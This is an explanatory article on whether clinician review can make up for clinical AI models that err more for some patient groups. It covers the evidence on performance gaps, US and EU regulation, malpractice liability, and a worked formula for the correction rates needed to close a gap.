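# Can clinicians be relied on to correct inaccurate clinical models?

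## What does it mean for a clinician to make up for a weak model?

A clinical model is software that turns patient data into a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation used in care. Some models calculate risk scores from a few laboratory results, some label X-rays, and some are large language models that answer questions about a patient in prose. Many make more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others. A common reply is that a clinician (the "human in the loop") reviews each output before it takes effect and will make up for the weakness. Compensation here means review good enough that the final decisions about the groups with more model errors are no worse than those about everyone else.

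### From a number to a decision

Most models produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, built a model for emergency departments that uses a urine sample to estimate how likely bacteria are to grow in the laboratory culture. The culture is the standard test, but its result arrives after the visit ends. The researchers counted a patient as infected if the estimate reached 28% and the clinician's note mentioned a symptom. A lower threshold would catch more infections but also put more uninfected people on antibiotics.

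Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. The pneumonia detector in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* flagged 205 of 250 men and 200 of 250 women with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 82% for men and 80% for women. It wrongly flagged 55 of 250 men and 73 of 250 women without pneumonia, a specificity of 78% for men and 71% for women. A performance gap is a difference in error rates between two groups. The two-point gap in missed cases could easily be chance. The seven-point gap in false alarms probably isn't, though its confidence interval only just excludes zero, and anyone who checked only sensitivity would have overlooked it.

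A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk of an illness, about 20 of them should fall ill. The cardiovascular model in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* was well calibrated, with a ratio of observed to expected events of 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients. A trustworthy probability helps a reviewing clinician see which outputs deserve a second look. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text, whether X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The model gave its answers an average probability of 97.6%, but half of them were wrong, so the probabilities would not help a clinician decide which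 answers to check.

### Why a model can be weaker for one group

When a model does poorly on a group of patients, the first explanation people give is that it had too few training cases from that group. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford that many developers use, 5.4% of the images come from Black patients and 56.4% from White patients, according to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. In another American collection, from the National Institutes of Health, under 1% of the images come from people over 80. Training reduces the model's average error, and errors on a small group have little effect on that average.

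Labels are a second source of error, because a model learns whatever its developers recorded as the truth. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* describes the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered. A widely used algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need. Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, so the algorithm rated their risk lower and fewer of them qualified for extra help. Past under-diagnosis also distorts labels. Clinicians systematically miss autism in girls, as *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* notes, and a screening tool that learns from past diagnoses may well miss it too. A developer who tests the tool against those same diagnoses will not detect the error.

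Models can also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that accompany a disease in the training data without being signs of it. Bones show age and soft tissue shows body weight, and a model may treat either as evidence of illness. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) ran something close to an experiment on age, using X-ray classifiers built on ready-made image models. After they mathematically erased most of the recoverable information about sex, race and age from the image data, age-related gaps in under-diagnosis shrank.

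*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that language models given identical neurological symptoms tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull, and rate their cases less urgent. The models sent men with the same symptoms to the emergency room. The condition is more common in young women, but that doesn't justify delaying their care. A reviewer may miss the error because they learned the same association in medical school and find the answer sensible.

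How much each cause contributes is mostly unknown. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026), a systematic review of 87 publications, counted the causes that researchers mention and found that 38% concerned the make-up of the data, 21% the design of the algorithm and 19% the labels. These counts don't measure how much harm each cause does. A measured gap in accuracy between groups can also mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports that a model of long-term opioid use after surgery looked markedly more accurate for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, but the difference shrank when researchers matched the groups on patient characteristics.

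### How large the gaps are

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful single study of compensation because it compared a model with human readers. A foundation model is a large model that can do many tasks without separate training for each. The one in this study, CheXzero, was trained on chest X-rays and their accompanying reports. In MIMIC, a collection of more than 350,000 images from Boston, CheXzero wrongly labelled ill patients as having "no finding" more often if they were women, aged 18 to 40, or Black, and more often still if they were Black women. Among women, the error rates for those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. In a Spanish collection, 31 of 48 findings had a gap of more than five points between the sexes, and 45 had a gap of more than 20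 points between the young and the very old.

A shortage of training images does not explain this well. CheXzero learned from MIMIC itself, where women account for nearly half of the images and patients aged 18 to 40 for almost as many as patients over 80. Shortcuts remain a possible explanation. A simple classifier run on CheXzero's internal data could identify patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. Three experienced radiologists who tried to identify race from the same films did little better than guessing. If race contributes to the model's errors, a radiologist cannot see the cue by looking harder at the film.

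Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert films. On the three findings they put first, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its gaps by sex, age and race were larger than theirs. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, because if Black women are as rare among the 666 films as in the whole collection, there are fewer than twenty of them. The direction of the difference is more believable, since a Vietnamese collection showed a similar pattern for sex and age. The radiologists read the films without the model, and their smaller gaps suggest that they have something to contribute. The study didn't test whether they would have contributed it with CheXzero's answer already on the screen.

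The gaps between patient groups vary widely in other X-ray studies. Alluhaibi lists gaps in sensitivity from one study, by Kurian and colleagues, that range from 6.2 percentage points between the sexes to 28.1 between racial groups. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* summarises results from Glocker and colleagues, who found performance about 7% below average for women on the "no finding" label and about 11% below average for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. Alluhaibi declined to pool the studies because they defined the gap differently, and that was surely right.

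The evidence on language models is much more mixed. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave 286 published teaching cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. They found 14 significant results in 288 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce at their threshold, and they didn't correct for the number of tests. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that the models are biased. The 14 effects were also modest, with odds ratios from 0.85 to 1.19.

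Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, corrected for multiple tests, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study of 17 models remained significant. Results varied instead with the choice of model and its settings, and the same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on dental X-rays. Race and sex labels shifted the models' ratings systematically, but by less than 6% of one step on the rating scales. By contrast, an earlier and very large audit by Omar and colleagues, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found that nine language models recommended mental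 health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for others with the same complaint, and the pattern held after correction.

These audits don't refute the X-ray studies. Swapping a word in a case description tests whether the word changes the answer. It can't show whether a model is less accurate on real films of Black patients, which is where Yang and colleagues found gaps. Kale and Bajwa did use real films, from a set with the same mix of findings in every group, and after correction they found no gap by sex or age in five open models. But two of those models detected none of 432 collapsed lungs, and a third answered "no" to nearly every question. A model that misses a condition in every patient will show no gap in detection between groups. Gaps depend on the model, task and group, so someone has to measure them each time.

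### The claim, and three versions of it

The strongest argument for clinician review is that clinicians can see the patient and have information the model lacks. Iscoe and colleagues, for example, deliberately kept age, sex, race and medical history out of their model's inputs, but the physician at the bedside has all four. The argument also holds that clinicians know where a tool goes wrong after working with it for some months, and that they have the final say, which is why regulators put weight on human oversight. For review to work, clinicians must recognise enough of the cases where the model is wrong and judge them correctly, but they don't have to be more accurate than the model on average.

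That argument is serious, and parts of it are true. Kale and Bajwa's failing models generated the phrase "lung fields are well-expanded" for films of collapsed lungs. A radiologist looking at the film can catch that error, but a physician who has only the text cannot.

Clinicians can know a tool's limits only if somebody has measured them, and only 7 of the 87 publications in Alluhaibi's review describe any monitoring of fairness after deployment. Clinicians also make errors, sometimes with the same patients the model serves poorly. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the White medical students and residents held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave lower pain ratings to a Black patient. In the urinary infection study, physicians caught 63.4% of infections and diagnosed an infection in 9.1% of the patients who had none. The model did better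 on both measures in all 19 patient groups. However, the researchers had chosen the 28% threshold so that the model would miss fewer infections than physicians in each group, and they had to infer the physicians' diagnoses from records and prescriptions.

People who say that clinicians "make up for" a model may mean that review reduces errors overall, reduces errors in the group the model serves worse, or closes the gap between groups. They often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it established the others. Suppose a model misses 10 of every 100 ill patients in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B, and the groups are equal in size. Each row below uses invented figures to show a possible result of adding a reviewer.

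| | Missed in A, per 100 | Missed in B, per 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Review helps only group A | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Review helps both groups | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Review closes the gap | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Total errors fall in all three cases, so if a trial reported only the total, all three would look like successes, including the one in which group B gained nothing. Where review helps both groups, patients in B are better off than before but further behind A. That isn't compensation, though whether it is acceptable is partly a moral question. Closing the gap doesn't prove success by itself either, since a reviewer could close it by missing 20 in each group.

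One party can reduce the other's weakness without removing it. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports an example in which a model partly made up for a weakness in clinicians. Three human experts classified disease on chest X-rays, and their accuracy differed between age groups by 11.8, 12.6 and 14.4 percentage points. With a new model's help, the differences fell to 8.5, 10.8 and 10.8 points, which were still larger than the model's own difference of 5.7 points.

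A clinician reviewing a model's output can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation fails to flag. A radiologist shows it by accepting "no collapsed lung" when an edge of lung is visible on the film, or by passing quickly over a film because the software raised no alert. The opposite failure is to reject a correct output and so make a wrong decision. Automation bias does most damage in the group where the model errs most, but general suspicion of the model in that group can also cause many errors. The pneumonia detector was weaker for women, yet it was still right about 377 of the 500 women in the test. A clinician who distrusted it for every woman would put those 377 correct answers at risk in order to catch 123 wrong ones.

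## Which laws and regulators rely on clinician review?

American and European rules on medical AI rely on clinicians to strike this balance between trust and suspicion. Under one American statute, whether a regulator examines software before it goes on sale depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The rules described below differ in how much they require of the review, but none sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch, either for patients in general or for any one group.

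### When American software escapes device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA explains how it reads the exemption in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. There are four conditions:

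1. The software must not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of readings from a sensor.
2. It must display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It must support a health professional's decisions or give that professional recommendations. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
4. The developer must intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them in diagnosing or treating a patient.

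An X-ray model such as CheXzero fails the first condition, so a company would need FDA review to sell it for diagnosis. Many risk scores can avoid this review, as can software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The reasoning behind the fourth condition is that professionals who understand where a recommendation comes from will use their own judgement, as they would with a textbook.

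That condition concerns what the developer intends, and a developer can usually meet it without showing that any clinician has ever caught an error. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain the intended use, inputs, method and validation results. It adds only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. The guidance isn't binding, so developers may meet the condition in other ways.

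Two of the FDA's recommendations concern patient groups. The first is that developers describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients, for example by sex and ethnicity. The second is that developers report results in a way that shows clinicians where the software may perform badly, including "sub-populations with untested or highly variable algorithm performance". These recommendations come very close to making it federal policy that clinicians compensate for a model's weaknesses. The four conditions don't limit the size of a performance gap, so a developer could find a large one, describe it in the labelling and leave clinicians to deal with it.

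The FDA warns that automation bias grows when people have no time to consider other information, so it treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from a few measurements can be exempt from oversight, but one that predicts the same events within 24 hours can't be. The distinction is sensible, but a clinician with a full waiting room may have no more time for a decision that isn't urgent than for one that is.

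The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software would normally fail the third condition, because a specific directive leaves less to the professional's judgement than a list of options does. In one of the agency's examples, software assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, for a clinician to review. A reviewer who sees only one answer isn't prompted to consider a second, and if the software wrongly ruled out an option for some group of patients, the omission is easy to miss. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes the January changes as incremental.

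The agency can ask for more from software that remains a device. Its guidance on computer-aided detection has long recommended reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software. These studies test the clinician and the model together, but an average over all patients can hide a group that gains nothing. The rules for newer tools are unsettled. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*), and it has since received hundreds of comments.

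### The anti-discrimination rule

The FDA regulates tools, while the Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates how hospitals, doctors and insurers use them. The office's rule on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210, implements the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act and applies to health programmes that receive federal money. The organisations it covers must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

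The wording of the first duty leaves a gap. CheXzero takes only a chest X-ray as input, and the urinary infection model of Iscoe and colleagues deliberately leaves out age, sex and race. On a plain reading, only the general ban would apply to these models, and a hospital could use either without having to look for a performance gap, even though CheXzero's internal data contained a good deal of information about patients' age and race.

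The HHS Office for Civil Rights seems to read its rule more broadly. Its letter to health organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), gives the pulse oximeter as an example of a tool that may need mitigation. This clip-on sensor can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, although nobody enters the patient's race into it. The office issued the letter ten days before the administration changed in January 2025, so its present leadership may take a narrower view.

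The letter also shows how much the office relied on staff. Its possible measures include having staff override and report discriminatory outputs, with "human in the loop" review by a qualified professional. The office suggests that hospitals teach staff about the oximeter's inflated readings and require them to consider other signs of respiratory trouble. An older equation estimates kidney function differently for Black patients, which led to fewer referrals to specialists. For that equation, the office's first suggestion is to switch to a version without the race adjustment. Replacing a flawed tool is surely safer where a replacement exists, because it doesn't depend on staff remembering their training.

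A hospital does not have to prove that its staff catch the errors. The office lists audits among the options and suggests checking whether staff comply with their oximeter training, though staff can comply fully and still reach the wrong decision. It requires no particular measure and judges reasonableness case by case. For instance, it expects more of a large hospital than of a small practice.

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 isn't among the affected provisions, and the rest of the regulation still applies, according to the official notice of the decision (Federal Register, 2026).

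### The end of the federal model card

Clinicians need to know about a model's weaknesses to make up for them. Since January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. The list, often called a model card, covers who built and funded the tool, the patients it is for, its training data, its performance and its known risks. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expected that these facts would let clinical users judge the algorithms' fairness, validity and safety for themselves.

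ONC's HTI-5 rule, finalised in October 2026, removes the model card requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, both from 28 December 2026. In the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents the whole package as a way to reduce burden and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's specific reasons for dropping the cards were that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule.

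The first of these reasons is a damaging admission for the other American rules. The FDA, which belongs to the same department, lets software escape device regulation partly because professionals can review the basis of its recommendations, and much of the information it wants them to have was on the model card. If clinicians seldom open the card, they probably seldom do the review either. (Whether they make better decisions when someone does tell them about a weakness is a separate question, and experiments have tested it.)

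A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some said the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. These objections seem only partly right to me if the aim is bedside review, but a purchasing committee can refuse a tool that performs badly for some of the hospital's patients, which a doctor on a shift cannot do. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but a large hospital system has more bargaining power than a rural clinic.

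A developer who claims the Cures Act exemption must still intend the software to be open to clinician review, so Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in concluding that the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for the many tools outside FDA review. But the FDA doesn't examine exempt software before it goes on sale, so a hospital that wants to know about a performance gap will mostly have to ask the developer.

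### What the European Union will require

As written, the EU's AI Act goes further than the American rules. It places duties on "providers", who develop AI systems, and on "deployers", such as hospitals, who use them. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if European device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

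Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that allow deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may endanger health. They must also cover, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. A clinician would need that information to know about a performance gap, but "when appropriate" gives providers some room to leave it out.

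Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a radiologist can be aware of the bias in general and still accept a wrong "no finding" on the film in front of her.

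Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. A hospital that just adds "review AI output" to every doctor's job description, without providing training or time, would have trouble meeting this standard.

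So the Act requires a capable reviewer and a system that such a person can oversee, but it doesn't require evidence that the reviewer corrects enough errors. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could become measurable if technical standards attach a test to it, such as inserting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch. Without such a test, a provider could argue that a clear screen and an override button are enough. Lawmakers included the article because some risks to health, safety and rights will remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, and oversight is meant to address those risks.

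None of these three articles applies to medical AI yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*), days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, which include medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support were ready first. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which could make performance gaps easier to measure. European device law applies in the meantime.

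### Who answers for a mistake?

*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), argues that this approach moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. According to the article, regulators borrowed the idea from engineering as a way to offer safety while AI spreads quickly. The approach assumes, it argues, that clinicians who are already short of time can look after patients and also reliably detect errors in systems whose workings they can't see. The article gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

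American malpractice law generally asks what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same position. A model's advice is one of the facts of that position, and neither following it nor rejecting it is a defence in itself. The endocrinologist faces four possible outcomes:

| | Clinician follows the flag | Clinician overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The nodule is a harmless cyst | Needless biopsy. The clinician may be liable for an injury if a careful colleague would have recognised the cyst. | Right decision, but the clinician has to document it, justify it and reassure the patient. |
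| The nodule is cancer | Right decision. | Late diagnosis. The clinician may be liable, and the patient's lawyer can point to a warning in the record. |

Overriding the model takes a doctor extra work even when the override is correct, and a wrong override leaves a written warning that the doctor dismissed. A doctor who follows a wrong flag can at least say that the software supported the decision. This difference is likely to push cautious doctors towards agreeing with the model. Agreement doesn't always mean more treatment, though. If the tool had missed a cancer and the doctor had agreed with it, the patient would have gone untreated.

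Some software is exempt from device regulation on the understanding that professionals will not rely primarily on it. A doctor who blames such software by saying "I did what it recommended" is in effect saying that they used it in a way its developer didn't intend.

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a third colleague argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors must decide case by case whether they are trusting a tool too much or too little. Myers, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, called this an "almost superhuman" burden. He reports that doctors complain a tool is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they don't know when or why. The three researchers also cite evidence that people consistently see physicians as more liable for AI-related harm than hospitals, vendors or regulators. This doesn't show how courts decide, but such perceptions may affect a doctor's fear of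 a lawsuit as much as court decisions do.

Patil and her colleagues want hospitals to take on more of the responsibility by providing checklists for judging AI advice, records that link the advice to what later happened to patients, and simulated cases for doctors to practise on safely. They also call for laws that settle who is responsible when a tool contributes to harm, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*. Tracking outcomes looks the most useful of these proposals, since doctors would learn when a tool tends to be wrong and, if the hospital sorted the results by patient group, for whom. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American provider organisations have gone further and asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices.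 They argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products.

### Relying less on the reviewer

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposes changing the clinician's job. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that national regulators and hospitals both leave part of the checking to the clinician at the bedside, who often lacks the time and knowledge to do it. Small and poorly funded hospitals rely on their clinicians most, because they have no specialist staff to test a model locally. Bias is also hard for anyone to spot from outside, because the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

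For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians limited and clearly defined roles, with training and continued monitoring. For example, clinicians might confirm that a scan belongs to the right patient and is of good enough quality for the model, which is much more manageable than looking for every possible error. In the longer term, he wants models that can work without constant review, including in places with few medical experts. Developers would have to test these models with minimal help from clinicians, and experts would later audit random samples of the models' decisions.

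If a hospital removed radiologists under this plan, the patients the model serves worst might lose some protection. In the study by Yang and colleagues, radiologists working alone had smaller gaps between patient groups than CheXzero did. Price would presumably answer that such a model isn't ready to work alone, and his proposed tests could show this before anyone relied on it. At present, a developer can cite clinician review as the safeguard and never learn how the model performs without it.

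Records of what human reviewers change would help to decide which tools are ready. One example comes from Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the software had not approved. These are decisions about coverage, and the figures don't show whether the reviewers were right. They do show that people will overrule software on a large scale in some settings, and that a government agency can record how often this happens.

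Random audits would need to include extra cases from small groups to protect them. If 5% of a hospital's patients are Black, a random sample of 400 decisions will include about 20 Black patients, and perhaps only two or three of them will have the disease in question. Auditors couldn't estimate a rate of missed diagnoses from so few cases.

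## How much correcting would it take to close a gap between groups?

A regulator who wanted to set a minimum share of wrong outputs for clinicians to catch would need a different number for each group of patients. Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of the patients in a group. The clinicians who review its outputs turn a share c of the wrong ones into right decisions (the correction rate). They also turn a share w of the right ones into wrong decisions (the false override rate). The final error rate E, which is the share of decisions that are still wrong after review, is then:

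E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The term e(1 − c) represents the model's errors that the clinician doesn't correct, and (1 − e)w represents the errors the clinician adds by overruling correct outputs. The formula treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that worries more about missed cancers than false alarms can apply it separately to patients with and without cancer.

### A worked example

In this example, the model errs in 10% of cases among 1,000 patients in group A and 20% among 1,000 in group B. Suppose clinicians review both groups equally well, correcting 50% of the wrong outputs (c) and wrongly changing 2% of the right ones (w). In group A, they correct 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and wrongly change 18 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 68 wrong decisions. In group B, they correct 100 of 200 and wrongly change 16 of 800, which leaves 116. The table compares these results with those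 from three other kinds of review.

| | c in A | c in B | w in A | w in B | Final errors in A | Final errors in B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | – | – | – | – | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Same review in both groups | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 4.8 |
| More errors caught in B | 50% | 74% | 2% | 2% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 0 |
| More errors caught in A | 80% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 3.8% | 17.6% | 13.8 |
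| Clinicians distrust the model in B | 50% | 74% | 2% | 15% | 6.8% | 17.2% | 10.4 |

If clinicians correct the same share of the model's errors in both groups, the gap narrows, but almost half of it remains. To bring group B's error rate down to 6.8%, they would have to correct 74% of the model's errors there. The model makes twice as many errors in group B as in the other group, so clinicians can leave only about half as large a share of them uncorrected.

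When c and w are the same in both groups, the final gap is the model's own gap multiplied by (1 − c − w), here 10 × 0.48. It reaches zero only when c and w add up to 100%. With a false override rate of 2%, clinicians would have to correct 98% of the model's errors, so they would be right equally often whether the model was right or wrong. If c and w add up to less than 100%, the gap closes only if clinicians do better on the group where the model does worse.

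If clinicians instead do better on group A, with c at 80% in A and 20% in B, both groups still gain, but the gap widens from 10 to 13.8 points.

The last row shows what might follow if a hospital warned its clinicians that the model is weak in B. They correct 148 of the 200 wrong outputs, 48 more than before, but also spoil 120 of the 800 right ones, 104 more than before. Final errors in B are 17.2%, compared with 11.6% without the warning. Even in B, the model has four right outputs for every wrong one, so one extra point of w adds as many errors as four extra points of c remove. At this level of c, the warning does net harm once w passes 8%.

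### Suspicion and discernment

A warning can make clinicians more willing to reject the model's outputs, or better at telling which ones are wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates these effects with signal detection theory, a standard way to describe how people distinguish signal from noise. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and is unrelated to the sensitivity of a diagnostic test. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before rejecting an output. Lowering it raises both c and w.

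*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. In the terms used here, d′ = z(c) − z(w), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. If c is 50% and w is 2%, d′ is about 2.05. If a warning makes clinicians more suspicious but no more discerning, d′ stays the same, so raising c to 74% also raises w to about 8%. Final errors in B are then 11.5%, almost the same as before the warning.

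Some extra suspicion in B is still justified. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the evidence needed to reject an output should depend on the ratio of right to wrong outputs, which is nine to one in A and four to one in B. But with a d′ of 2.05, the best criterion would only reduce final errors in B to about 10.8%. Correcting 74% of errors while keeping w at 2% requires a d′ of about 2.7. (These figures assume bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs.) To reach that d′, clinicians would need more information about the individual patient, such as the result of a second test.

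### When both fail on the same patients

That extra information has to come from a source that doesn't fail on the same patients as the model. Suppose clinicians working alone would be wrong about 150 of the 1,000 patients in B. If their errors were unrelated to the model's, they would correctly judge 85% of the 200 patients the model gets wrong, which is above the 74% they need. But if 100 of their 150 errors fell among those 200 patients, they would correctly judge only half of them. Their overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a hospital that measured only that couldn't tell which case it was in.

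Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals count these overlaps directly. They sort cases by whether the clinician and the model are both right, only one is wrong, or both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as often.

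Some cases are harder for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than chance would predict. Amoei and colleagues also cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* for the finding that lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. Shared teaching can also lead model and doctor to make the same errors, as with the young women whose symptoms point both towards a less urgent diagnosis.

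Clinicians and models usually share only some of their errors, which is the best argument for having a person review the model. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, at least one human first reader missed 15 of 95 cancers, and the AI missed 8. Both missed a disproportionate number of lobular cancers. But four of the cancers that people missed appeared as an asymmetry or a patch of increased density, and the AI missed none of that kind.

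*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to c and w, though with online raters and AI safety tasks. Without help, groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, but on only 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the items it got wrong, and their error rate on the items it got right was about 16%. With these last two figures, the formula gives a final error rate of 38%, compared with 35% for Sonnet alone. The comparison between raters with and without help doesn't prove that the help caused the difference, and the assistant lacked the web search that Sonnet had on some tasks. The study also found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so a person may still be a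 better check than a second model.

Overlap between a model's evidence and a clinician's can mislead even a careful clinician. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people treat a model's advice as independent although it rests on evidence they have already used. Say a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a shadow on the film triples the odds. The chance is now 25%. If the model flags the film because of the same shadow and the clinician counts the flag as new evidence, the odds triple again and the chance seems to be 50%. In the paper's mathematical model, advice from a weak AI makes people's decisions worse when the overlap is moderate. When the overlap is high, letting either the person or the AI decide alone is always better.

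No fixed rule for combining the two opinions removes this problem. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) covers rules that answer a yes-or-no question using only the probabilities given by two well-calibrated judges. It proves that unless such a rule practically always sides with the same judge, it does worse than the less accurate judge in some situations. Calibration isn't enough, because a clinician who is 90% sure in each of 100 cases and right in 90 may still be wrong in every case where the model disagrees.

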